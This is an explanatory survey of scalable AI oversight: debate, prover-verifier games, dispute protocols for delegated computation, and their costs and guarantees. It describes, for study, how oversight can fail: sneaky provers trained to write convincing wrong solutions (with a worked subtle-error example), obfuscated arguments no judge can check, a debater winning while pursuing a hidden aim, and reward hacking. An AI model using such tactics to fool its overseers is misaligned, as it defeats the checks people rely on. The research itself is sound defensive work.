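# Proposers and challengers in AI oversight: who attacks a claim, what it costs and what gets caught

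## Who proposes, who challenges, who judges and who bears the cost

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot check unaided, either because the system is more capable than the supervisor or because it produces more than anyone has time to read. One family of approaches splits the checking among parties with opposed interests. A proposer commits to a claim, a challenger spends effort trying to show it is wrong, and a judge with less time or skill than either of them decides. Courts and code review work roughly this way. Researchers have applied the arrangement to training language models and to checking computations run on rented machines, and companies use a version of it when they pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems.

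### One wrong step in 1,024

Suppose a coding model submits a change to a payment system, with a written trace of 1,024 steps showing that the change does what the customer asked. Step 700 wrongly rounds an amount down where the specification calls for rounding up. The coding model is the proposer. A second model, the challenger, reads the trace and looks for a fault. It is also a critic, which is a challenger that is an AI model arguing before a judge. The judge is the engineer who must approve or reject the change.

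At a minute per step, the engineer would need about 17 hours to read the whole trace. Ten steps picked at random would include step 700 about one time in a hundred. If the critic points to step 700, the engineer needs a minute to check it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar dispute to its end. The reviewing model objects to what a function returns, the coding model traces the function, and the dispute narrows to one library call and then to which version of the library runs in production. An engineer can settle that point without understanding the rest of the change.

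The engineer saves work only if the critic finds step 700 and has a reason to report it. A critic that is too weak to find the error, or that gains nothing by reporting it, can leave the engineer worse off than before, because its silence looks like approval.

### Order, search and stakes

A claim is harder to challenge if the proposer can change it after hearing the objection, as when the coding model may rewrite step 700 in response to the critic. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) measured this effect in a small experiment. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel per turn to a judge program that could not see the rest. With six pixels revealed, the honest program won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% when it did not. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%.

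In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the follower will see it and choose the best reply. Here the leader is the coding model. Because a critic will read its trace, the model does best with a trace that survives the best available objection. Strictly, the model commits to a way of writing every trace, and a single trace is one product of that strategy. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player has reason to abandon. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best one against the others' current strategies, while in a Stackelberg equilibrium the leader also accounts for how the follower would respond to a change.

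The order of play can decide whether an oversight scheme works. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied a game in which a strong, untrusted model (the prover) tries to persuade a weaker, trusted one (the verifier) of an answer, right or wrong. They compared eight orders of play. When the verifier chose its strategy first and saw the problem only afterwards, every equilibrium was a reliable checking procedure. This no longer held when the prover chose first. The verifier could then adapt to the prover's strategy and do at least as well as guessing from base rates, so the prover did best by sending messages with no information in them. When both chose at once, the equilibria included one in which the verifier ignored the prover. So a proposer can reasonably move before a challenger, but the judge should set its standard of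 proof before the proposer moves, expecting the proposer to exploit any weakness in it.

Locating the error is a separate task for the critic. The coding model has to get 1,024 steps right, while the critic has to find only one that is wrong. Under the rules Irving and his co-authors wrote, a debater can win by refuting a single one of the opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every point they leave unanswered. This rule favours the critic when anyone can recheck the disputed step. But a failing test may show both models that the change is broken without showing which of the 1,024 steps is wrong, and a proposer can write an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate.

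In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from going easy on its opponent. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a game close to this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, training one Gemini model to play both a generator of mathematical solutions and a critic of them. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the generator received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards add up to one instead of zero, which doesn't change the equilibria.

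Money can serve the same purpose. In the dispute protocols some blockchain systems use, the winner recovers its deposit and the losers forfeit theirs, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025). Bounties are more lopsided, because the finder of a valid flaw gains while a researcher who finds nothing loses the time spent looking. None of these rewards quite matches what the judge wants, since a critic paid for winning also gains by persuading the engineer that step 12 is wrong when it is correct.

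### What completeness and soundness promise

Theorists describe a scheme's reliability with two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest proposer with a true claim wins. Soundness means that a false claim loses when the challenger is honest. This rules out false acceptances, in which a judge approves a wrong claim. Either guarantee is trivial to achieve alone, since an engineer can get soundness by rejecting every change or completeness by approving every change.

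Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, put numbers to both, choosing c and s with c > ½ > s:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest proposer gets the judge to accept it with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, an honest challenger holds the probability of acceptance to at most s, whatever the proposer does.

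Running the debate several times and taking the majority result widens the gap between c and s.

In the older theory of interactive proofs, one prover faces one verifier, and soundness means that no prover can trick the verifier into accepting a false claim. Adding a challenger reduces the judge's work but makes the guarantee depend on the challenger's conduct. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for checking machine-learning work that a client has outsourced to computing providers, guarantees the right result if at least one provider is honest. If every provider returns the same wrong output, no dispute begins and the client accepts it.

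Language models do not meet either guarantee perfectly, so *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses approximate versions. The verifier should accept most of a helpful prover's correct solutions and seldom accept wrong solutions from an attacker with a limited budget for improving them. This soundness holds only against attacks up to the strength of those already tried.

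### Four costs

These schemes all require four kinds of work, but they differ in who bears the burden of each: stating the claim, searching for an error, filing and defending a challenge, and deciding. For the payment change, stating the claim takes the computing used to write the 1,024 steps, and searching takes the computing the critic uses to read them. The challenge involves the exchange over step 700, plus any exchange over a groundless complaint about step 12, and deciding takes a minute of the engineer's time.

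| Scheme | Stating the claim | Searching for an error | Filing and defending a challenge | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Proposing model | Critic | Both models | Human or weaker model |
| Prover-verifier games | Prover | Verifier | Nobody | Verifier |
| Dispute protocols for delegated computation | Provider that ran the program | Other providers, by running it again | Both sides, often with deposits | Referee, by redoing one operation |
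| Bounties | Owner of the system | Outside researchers, at their own risk | Researcher reports, owner responds | Owner's staff or an outside arbiter |

In debate, the proposer and challenger are separate partly in name only, because a single developer usually pays for both models and the judge. Each model does have its own computing budget and reward. Prover-verifier games have no challenger after training. Kirchner and colleagues train a "sneaky" prover to write convincing wrong solutions, which the verifier learns from, but in use the verifier has to find errors itself.

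In dispute protocols, searching for errors takes the most work. In *Two protocols for delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2012), a client gives the same job to two or more servers and is guaranteed a correct answer if at least one is honest. This at least doubles the computation. The alternative, a cryptographic proof of correctness, needs no challenger, but Arun and colleagues put the computation needed to produce one at no less than 10,000 times that needed to run the program. Their own protocol keeps the total overhead below a factor of ten, and the referee recomputes a single operation, using about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

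A challenger may also need funds on hand. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) concerns rollups, which process blockchain transactions away from the main chain and post the results to it. One honest participant can block a false result in a rollup if it has enough tokens to take part in the dispute.

### The 2018 debate proposal

Most of the AI work builds on a debate game from Irving and colleagues. Two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The roles are symmetric in that both debaters answer and both attack, and the same network can play both. Neither debater has to lie, and they may even give the same answer.

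The whole proposal depends on one empirical claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In its example, two debaters argue over where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge hears only some of the considerations for and against the two places, but if both debaters are strong, the line of argument they chose to contest is evidence about all the others.

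"AI safety via debate" models the human judge as an algorithm H to show which questions debate could settle in principle. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one model may offer a statement x for H to check, H can answer the questions in NP, which have the form ∃x H(q, x). If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some opening statement survives every reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns may grow polynomially, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time.

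The judge can settle a dispute over a long computation by checking a single step. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains a lie, and they repeat the exchange on that half. For the 1,024-step change, ten halvings leave one step for the judge, and a computation of 2<sup>100</sup> steps would need only a hundred. But to say which half is wrong, Bob must know the true state at the midpoint, and for 2<sup>100</sup> steps no machine could work it out. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper presents its complexity results as analogies only. The halving method also fails when the steps involve chance, since a liar can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the end result is extremely unlikely.

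Symmetric roles also assume that the debaters are equally strong. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. The proposed remedy is for both to share one network. Seven years later, in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving still insisted that Bob has to know what Alice knows, and that the argument fails if he faces a different or stronger model.

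### Why the two sides got different jobs

Who does more of the work matters only when computing is limited. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues required that the honest side be able to win with a polynomial amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing. Their design needs a long written record. The proposer sets out an argument complete enough for a human to check in principle, and the challenger points to a fault in it, a division of labour known as cross-examination. In prover-estimator debate, a 2025 design that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues illustrate with the code-review dispute, the challenger instead puts a probability on each part of the argument, and the proposer has to show which probability is wrong. If neither side can find the flaw, the challenger wins.

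Rival answers are also less practical for long tasks. They suit a choice between Alaska and Bali, but a software change would require a second program, and the engineer would have another thousand steps to compare. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the proposer produces a solution and the critic agrees or disagrees with it. Both can win, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and the critic doesn't need to invent an objection to correct work.

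### Consultancy, the case without a challenger

To test whether a challenger adds anything, experimenters need a comparison without one. They usually use consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it, but nobody opposes it. In many experiments the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. According to the survey of earlier experiments in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in that setting are less accurate than judges of debates, and with human consultants many mistakes happen because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence.

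Beating this baseline shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) observe in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. Elasky and colleagues instead use open consultancy, where the model picks its own answer and then defends it. This removes the forced lying, but today's models mostly choose correctly on the questions in such tests, so a judge who believed everything the model said would score well while providing no oversight.

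Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much a model gains by being honest. They take the logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to the model's answer when the model argues for the truth, and subtract the logarithm of that probability when it argues for a falsehood. If the judge assigns 0.8 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. In their trial on 100 school mathematics problems, debate gave honesty the largest advantage of the schemes they tried. Consultancy gave it a smaller advantage than having the judge decide without hearing from the model.

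## What the proposer must put on record

The critic in the payment example can attack only what the coding model has written down. If the model records only its final result, the critic can dispute that result, but the engineer has to redo the whole job to settle the dispute. If the model records all 1,024 steps, the engineer can settle the dispute by checking one of them. A fuller record leaves the judge less to do, but it takes the proposer more work to produce and reveals more of the proposer's information.

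### Cross-examination

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. They call the smallest sufficient number the debate query complexity of a problem. Their main tool is cross-examination. They model the computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each take two bits and produce one. If each of the coding model's steps counts as a gate, the procedure runs as follows:

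1. The proposer writes down the value of every gate, including the final output.
2. The challenger either accepts the record or names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads the value recorded for that gate and the values recorded for its two inputs, and checks them against the gate's rule.
4. If the values break the rule, the challenger wins. Otherwise the proposer wins.

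The challenger can also win by pointing to the final gate, if the output recorded there contradicts the answer the proposer is defending.

An honest proposer is safe under these rules because every gate in a correct record passes the check. A dishonest proposer can be caught because a record that ends in a wrong output must break a rule somewhere. If the original inputs were right and every gate followed from its inputs, the output would be right too.

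The challenger writes log₂(s) bits to name one of s gates. The judge reads those bits, plus one bit for the disputed gate and two for its inputs, which gives the bound log₂(s) + 3. For the payment change, log₂(1,024) is 10, so the judge reads 13 bits. Real steps are longer than one bit, but the proportions are similar. The engineer reads a step number, the step itself and the two earlier steps it relies on.

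The critic has to name the step where the error enters. Once step 700 rounds the amount down, steps 701 to 1,024 may all follow correctly from the wrong amount. A critic that notices the wrong total at the end and points to step 1,024 loses, because that step correctly adds its inputs.

The record must also be fixed before the critic chooses a step. If the coding model could fill in values afterwards, it could invent two inputs that make any disputed step look right. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a second safeguard by letting the parties question independent copies of a debater, which cannot adapt their answers to a dispute they cannot see. With a language model, this only requires deleting the earlier messages from the model's context and asking again.

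### The judge's reading and the challenger's search

A proposer can also keep a much shorter record. In another procedure from the 2026 paper, the two sides start at the output and work back through the circuit, taking turns to pick which input to follow, until they reach an original input that the judge can look up. The judge reads one bit per level of the circuit, plus one. A balanced tree of 1,023 gates has only ten levels, so the judge reads 11 bits. In the payment trace, each step may depend on the one before, so there are 1,024 levels and the judge reads 1,025 bits. For long chains of reasoning, then, the judge reads far less if the proposer writes everything down.

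If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, no procedure can let the judge read much fewer than log₂(n) bits. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can reach at most 2<sup>ℓ</sup> different places across all possible sequences of reads. The judge must be able to reach every input bit, so ℓ is at least log₂(n). Letting the judge choose places at random and err up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by only three bits.

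The paper's central theorem is that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE, the polynomial-memory class that the 2018 debate game reaches, by allowing the solver a hint that depends only on the length of the input. The new part is how little the judge has to read. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. The proposer writes out the calculation the judge would have made after reading the whole debate, the challenger points to a mistake in it, and the judge checks that one place.

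Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem, but 20 is the minimum for an input of that size. Their formula gives a bound of 43 bits for a circuit with a trillion gates (the square of a million), which is still very little to read.

The theorem covers only the judge's reading, not the work of writing the record or finding the error in it, and it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the payment example, the critic may have to check all 1,024 steps to find a wrong one, and it must check them all to be sure that none is wrong. At the engineer's pace, checking them all would take the critic the same 17 hours. The paper lists the case of debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

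### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their 2023 design doubly efficient because it limits the honest side's computation as well as the judge's. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but cannot be inspected. The debaters predict its answers from what they have learned about people. The judge asks actual people, and the design aims to keep those questions rare.

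If human judgement is deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same question, two versions work. In the halving game from the 2018 proposal, the challenger can find the true midpoint by running the computation, because it now has only a polynomial number of steps, T. In cross-examination, the proposer writes out the full record at the start.

The paper's main result covers judgements on which people may disagree. In its example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and has to decide whether each study contains a clear methodological flaw. Because raters may disagree about a study, the proposer records the probability that a rater would call it flawed, such as 75%, rather than just "flawed".

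The two sides must then turn this probability into a definite entry so that the computation can continue. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part. If the result is at most 0.75, the entry is "flawed". As long as either side chose its number at random, the other cannot influence the outcome. This prevents a liar from picking convenient random outcomes, which was possible in the 2018 halving game. At any step the challenger may stop the debate and dispute the stated probability. The judge then puts the question to many raters and compares the share who say "flawed" with the proposer's figure.

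The work required depends on how much small errors in these probabilities can shift the final answer. The paper measures this with a Lipschitz constant, K. If every judgement's probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. Suppose an approval needs 1,024 separate judgements to come out "yes", and raters are certain to say "yes" to each. If the probability of a "yes" drops by 1/1,024 on every judgement, the chance of approval falls from 1 to about 0.37. K is about 1,024 here, close to the maximum for a computation of this length. When the answer rests on a single judgement, K is about 1.

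The table gives the required resources up to constant factors, where S is the memory the computation uses and *l* is the length of one question to the human judge.

| Version | Proposer and challenger, each | Judge's time | Questions to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, fixed judgements | T log T | S log T | A constant number |
| Cross-examination, fixed judgements | T log T | *l* log T | A constant number |
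| Cross-examination, varying judgements | K² T log T | K² + *l* log T | K² |

When judgements vary, an honest proposer with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and a false claim gets through at most 40% of the time. The scheme saves human effort only if K² is much smaller than T. For 1,024 steps, K must be well below 32, but it is far higher than that for the chain of 1,024 necessary approvals.

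The human judge takes part only in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that, once the model is in use, the proposer's output be trusted unless the challenger objects, so any error the challenger misses would be accepted.

### Twenty million judgements

A constant number of questions may still be large. The paper sets a precision parameter d to 150K and has the judge draw 192d² log 100 samples for the one disputed step. With K = 1, d is 150 and d² is 22,500. The proof uses natural logarithms, so the judge needs 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 samples, or about 19.9 million. At a minute each, settling that one step takes 38 years of uninterrupted work, while the engineer could have read the whole trace in 17 hours.

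The debaters need more, because each draws 192d² log(100T) samples of its own predictions at every step. For 1,024 steps, that comes to about 50 million samples per step and 51 billion for the whole trace.

These figures are upper limits that make a proof work against any opponent, however powerful. They show that a certain number of samples is enough, but not how many a real debate needs. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a version of the proof by the same authors that a computer can check, uses different constants, which they advise readers to trust over the ones in the paper. The theorem establishes that the number of human judgements stays the same as the record grows, but with these constants and K = 1, the judge would save effort only on computations that involve more than about 20 million judgements.

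Even with a tighter proof, the scheme would still need many answers from raters. With K = 1, the judge rules against a proposer whose stated probability is off by 1/600 or more. By ordinary sampling theory, measuring a share of raters that precisely takes a few hundred thousand answers, while telling 75% from 65% takes about a hundred. Anyone building such a scheme would therefore choose a much looser tolerance, and would need a computation whose answer stays the same despite errors of that size. A loose tolerance also gives the proposer some freedom in what it reports, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a proposer can use such freedom to pursue a hidden aim while still winning.

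### Records that survive a few errors

K is a single worst-case figure for a whole computation. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) ties the work required to the particular argument the proposer puts forward. Suppose the proposer defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most correct papers in a field support it, and puts the share at two thirds. If that majority does not exist, at most half the papers support the assumption, so the proposer must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. A challenger who picks at random from the two thirds will hit a misreported paper with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4, so it can find the lie by checking a handful of papers.

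Now suppose the proposer says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption. One misreported paper is enough to reverse the majority, and the challenger may have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, the challenger can instead object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if it can demonstrate this, the proposer loses.

Li and colleagues call this sensitivity ρ, and it equals 4 in the example with two thirds. If the argument has d layers, with each paper's correctness resting on further claims, the challenger needs on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> attempts to find the error. For three layers, that is 64 attempts, compared with 99³, or about 970,000, for an exhaustive search. Li and colleagues also prove that no scheme that treats human judgement as a black box can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Prover-estimator debate covers the same class of problems,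 but its guarantees hold only on average.

The proposer's record must now be robust as well as complete. This can hurt an honest proposer, because a true claim will lose if its only available argument is fragile. The payment trace is as fragile as an argument can be, because every one of its 1,024 steps has to be right. Its ρ is therefore 1,024, and the critic is back to checking everything.

A challenger may be unnecessary if the record is robust enough. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two properly motivated models of equal ability, one of them truthful, and that none of this is guaranteed. In their scheme, a single proposer lists every question it would ask a human, with the answers, and sends the judge a checksum, a short number calculated from the list. The checksum commits the proposer to that list, or at least to something close to it.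 The proposer then proves cryptographically that its conclusion follows from the list, and the judge asks real people a few of the listed questions.

This works when the conclusion would stand even if a small fraction of the answers were wrong. If that fraction is 1%, a false conclusion requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, and 300 random checks will find at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time. Spot checks fail when a single wrong answer could change the conclusion. Chen and colleagues point to an earlier proof that no scheme with a single proposer can handle every computation of this kind efficiently. They suggest making the computation more robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. An engineer can't do that with a rounding rule in step 700, so the payment change still needs someone to look for the error.

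### Two providers and one disputed operation

For machine-learning jobs on rented hardware, finding the disputed step takes almost no work. Canetti and colleagues introduced a method for such jobs called refereed delegation, in which two providers run the same job from the same starting state. If they end in different states, there must be a first step at which they diverged, and at least one of them got that step wrong. The original method finds that step by binary search, halving the disputed stretch each time.

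The Verde protocol from Arun and colleagues adapts this to neural networks. While training a model, each provider saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters and the optimiser's working data. It sends the referee a hash of each, a short fingerprint that in practice only identical data will reproduce. Verde doesn't use binary search, because with fewer than a hundred checkpoints it is quicker for the providers to send all the hashes at once. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ, and both providers rerun the training steps between it and the previous checkpoint, saving checkpoints more often. If they save 20 checkpoints per round, narrowing 1,024 training steps down to one takes three rounds, compared with ten for binary search.

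Redoing even a single training step of a large model takes too much computation for the referee, so a second phase narrows the dispute to one operation within the step, such as a matrix multiplication. Both providers know the order of the operations. Each provider hashes a description of every operation along with its inputs and outputs, and the referee looks for the first mismatch. The checkpoint hashes from the first phase already incorporate these hashes, so a provider cannot change its record between phases. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the client's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee sides with the provider that can prove its value appears in the part of the record they both accept. The referee redoes the operation only if they agree on the inputs but differ on the output.

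All this assumes that two honest providers get identical results down to the last bit, which ordinary hardware does not ensure. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different graphics chips add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that forces the same order everywhere, at the price of leaving some of the chip's parallel capacity idle. They measured the extra running time against standard software on several Nvidia chips:

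| Model and task | T4, 16 GB | A100, 40 GB | A100, 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), inference | 74% | 84% | |
| DistilBERT, training | 258% | 312% | |
| Llama-1B, inference | 218% | 58% | |
| Llama-1B, training | 374% | 67% | |
| Llama-8B, inference | | | 98% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | | | 126% |

The client pays for two providers, so training Llama-1B takes about 3.3 times as much computing as an ordinary run on the 40 GB chip and about 9.5 times as much on the T4. A dispute adds little, since the providers rerun less than 6% of the job with 20 checkpoints per round and about 1% with 100. More checkpoints need more storage, however, and for Llama-8B's parameters it rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

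Most of the authors work at Gensyn, a company with a commercial interest in such a protocol. Their tests covered small models on single chips at 32-bit precision. Developers usually train large models on many chips and at lower precision, which RepOps did not yet support. The authors also warn that two providers renting from the same data centre could fail in the same way, and they leave payments and deposits to later work.

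Verde's challenger runs the same job as the other provider, so it does not have to read and judge that provider's record. The referee finds the error by comparing two lists of hashes. This works only because the client specified the program exactly. Two coding models asked to fix the same payment system would write different programs, and the first difference between their traces would not show which was wrong. Verde also checks only that a provider ran the program as written. If the specified program wrongly rounds down, both providers will round down and the referee will see no dispute.

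### What the record costs the proposer

The judge does less work partly because the proposer does more. Doubly-efficient debate needs a complete record that humans can check, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a key limitation. They note that a very capable system may reach correct answers by computations for which no such record exists. If a model is right about the payment system but cannot break its reasoning into checkable steps, it has no record to defend.

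The proposer must also disclose its records, because a challenger can attack only what it can see, but some proposers have good reasons to keep their records private. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, give the example of a company whose AI system has designed a drug molecule. A prospective partner wants evidence that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests, but the molecule's structure is a trade secret. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if it convinces the other side that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Such proofs exist for ordinary computations. Chiesa and colleagues found that in general they do not exist for computations that consult an oracle, such as a laboratory test or a physician's judgement, even if the judge may work for as long as the full computation takes.

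The argument uses a table with one row for every possible molecule and one column for every test. The company claims that some molecule passes every test. A cheating company could pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passed them all, and then behave exactly as an honest company would with those results. The partner would receive the same kind of messages from both. The partner can tell them apart only by having the laboratory test that molecule, which requires knowing its structure.

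Adding an opponent can make checking much shorter, but in general it cannot make checking private. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can pass it to the judge. If only the proposer knows it, an honest opponent works from public information alone, so the judge could play the opponent's part. The debate then reduces to one proposer facing one judge, and the same argument applies. The theorem concerns computations in general, with test results modelled as random and an honest opponent whose computing is limited, so particular checks may still be possible without disclosure.

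Chiesa and colleagues propose a way around the problem that needs no opponent. The laboratory digitally signs each result. The company can then prove, in zero knowledge, that it holds a complete set of signed results supporting its claim, and the partner never has to order a test. The laboratory still sees every molecule it tests, and the partner has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results.

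## Making the proposer's work easy to check

A complete record is of little use to an engineer who cannot follow it. If the coding model wrote its 1,024 steps in a terse private notation, settling a dispute over step 700 would take far longer than a minute. Developers can shift this burden to the proposer by training it to write so that mistakes are easy to see, or by requiring it to answer spot checks that it would probably fail if its result were wrong. Neither approach needs a challenger once the model is in use.

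### A prover that always argues for yes

Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in 2021 for questions with a yes-or-no answer. The prover earns a reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong, while the verifier earns one only for answering correctly. If the true answer is yes, both gain when the prover sends evidence the verifier can confirm, but if it is no, the prover can gain only by deceiving the verifier. The verifier cannot tell in advance which case it faces, so it does best to rely only on evidence it can check.

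In one demonstration, a verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of a plus sign, and the verifier learned to check that spot. If the image had none, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. In the same study, verifiers trained alongside a fully cooperative prover were easy to deceive.

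### Helpful and sneaky provers

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues extended the game from plus signs, which the prover can point to, to school word problems, where the verifier has to read a solution. They used models from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. A single prover played two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that convinced it.

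The team added 100,000 synthetic problems to an existing set and gave half of the problems to each model, so that the two never trained on the same one. Every problem had a known answer, which let a program mark each solution right or wrong. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
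2. The prover wrote batches of solutions in both roles, and reinforcement learning strengthened whatever earned a high reward.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones that had worked, joined the verifier's examples for the next round. Both models then restarted from their original state, so only the examples carried over.

The most successful reward compared each solution's score with the average for its batch. A solution at or below the average received −1, whether or not it was correct. A solution that beat the average by V′ received V′ if it suited the prover's role and −V′ if it didn't. A helpful prover was therefore penalized more for a correct solution that scored below average (−1) than for an incorrect one that scored 0.5 above average (−0.5).

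A more obvious reward, which always penalised solutions that did not suit the role, worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell right solutions from wrong ones by style without checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could distinguish helpful from sneaky solutions throughout training under this reward, but did little better than chance by the last round under the better one.

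The sneaky solutions became subtler in later rounds. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), includes a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the first round multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. One from the third round gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the first uses the wrong number from the question, 5 instead of 3.

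The sneaky prover attacks the verifier with wrong solutions of its own, which serve as hard training cases. Unlike the challenger in the payment example, it never reads the coding model's trace or objects to step 700.

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against them. After the first round, no prover broke a verifier a hundredth of its size within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size could still be broken until the last of the five rounds. The method failed when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, perhaps because it was too weak to check anything. It also failed when the two were the same size, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. Poor tuning may instead explain both failures.

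### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were valid, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. After dropping four people who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgments.

For comparison, the researchers trained a model only to get the right final answer. It began solving each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The game therefore kept solutions about as readable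 as the original model's while the model improved, but did not make them more readable.

Kirchner and colleagues also report that people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. This comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result, and the team calls the pilot potentially flawed. Even the main study tested people under time pressure on school mathematics, not experts on work they could not have done themselves.

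### The legibility tax

The readable model solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers. According to OpenAI, it improved half as much. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies at about 60% for the readable model and 80% for the other. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax.

Kirchner and colleagues thought their method might overstate the tax, because the prover had to find the answer and justify it in the same text. They suggested training a second model to turn rough working into a readable solution. They also warned that training a model to make its working look good might teach it to hide its intentions.

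Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. A translator learns to rewrite the solver's working into a solution that has the same final answer and convinces the verifier. A sneaky translator, which is told the correct answer, learns to argue convincingly for a different one. The design aims for completeness, soundness and faithfulness (the translation always keeps the solver's answer).

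Kirchner and colleagues also required a checkable prover to be right on every problem. Without that requirement, a solver's translations can be checkable even if the solver is wrong on some problems. Kim and Lee prove that, when the verifier commits to its strategy first, the players are in equilibrium exactly when all three properties hold. If some wrong solution could fool the verifier, the sneaky translator would switch to it, and the verifier would do better with another strategy. If a translation changed the solver's answer, the translator would gain by changing it back.

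The proof assumes the verifier can choose a strategy that classifies every solution perfectly, but a judge much weaker than the proposer may have no such strategy. The training also departs from the theorem, in which the faithful translator gains by being convincing even when the solver is wrong. The reward used in training penalises the translator for that.

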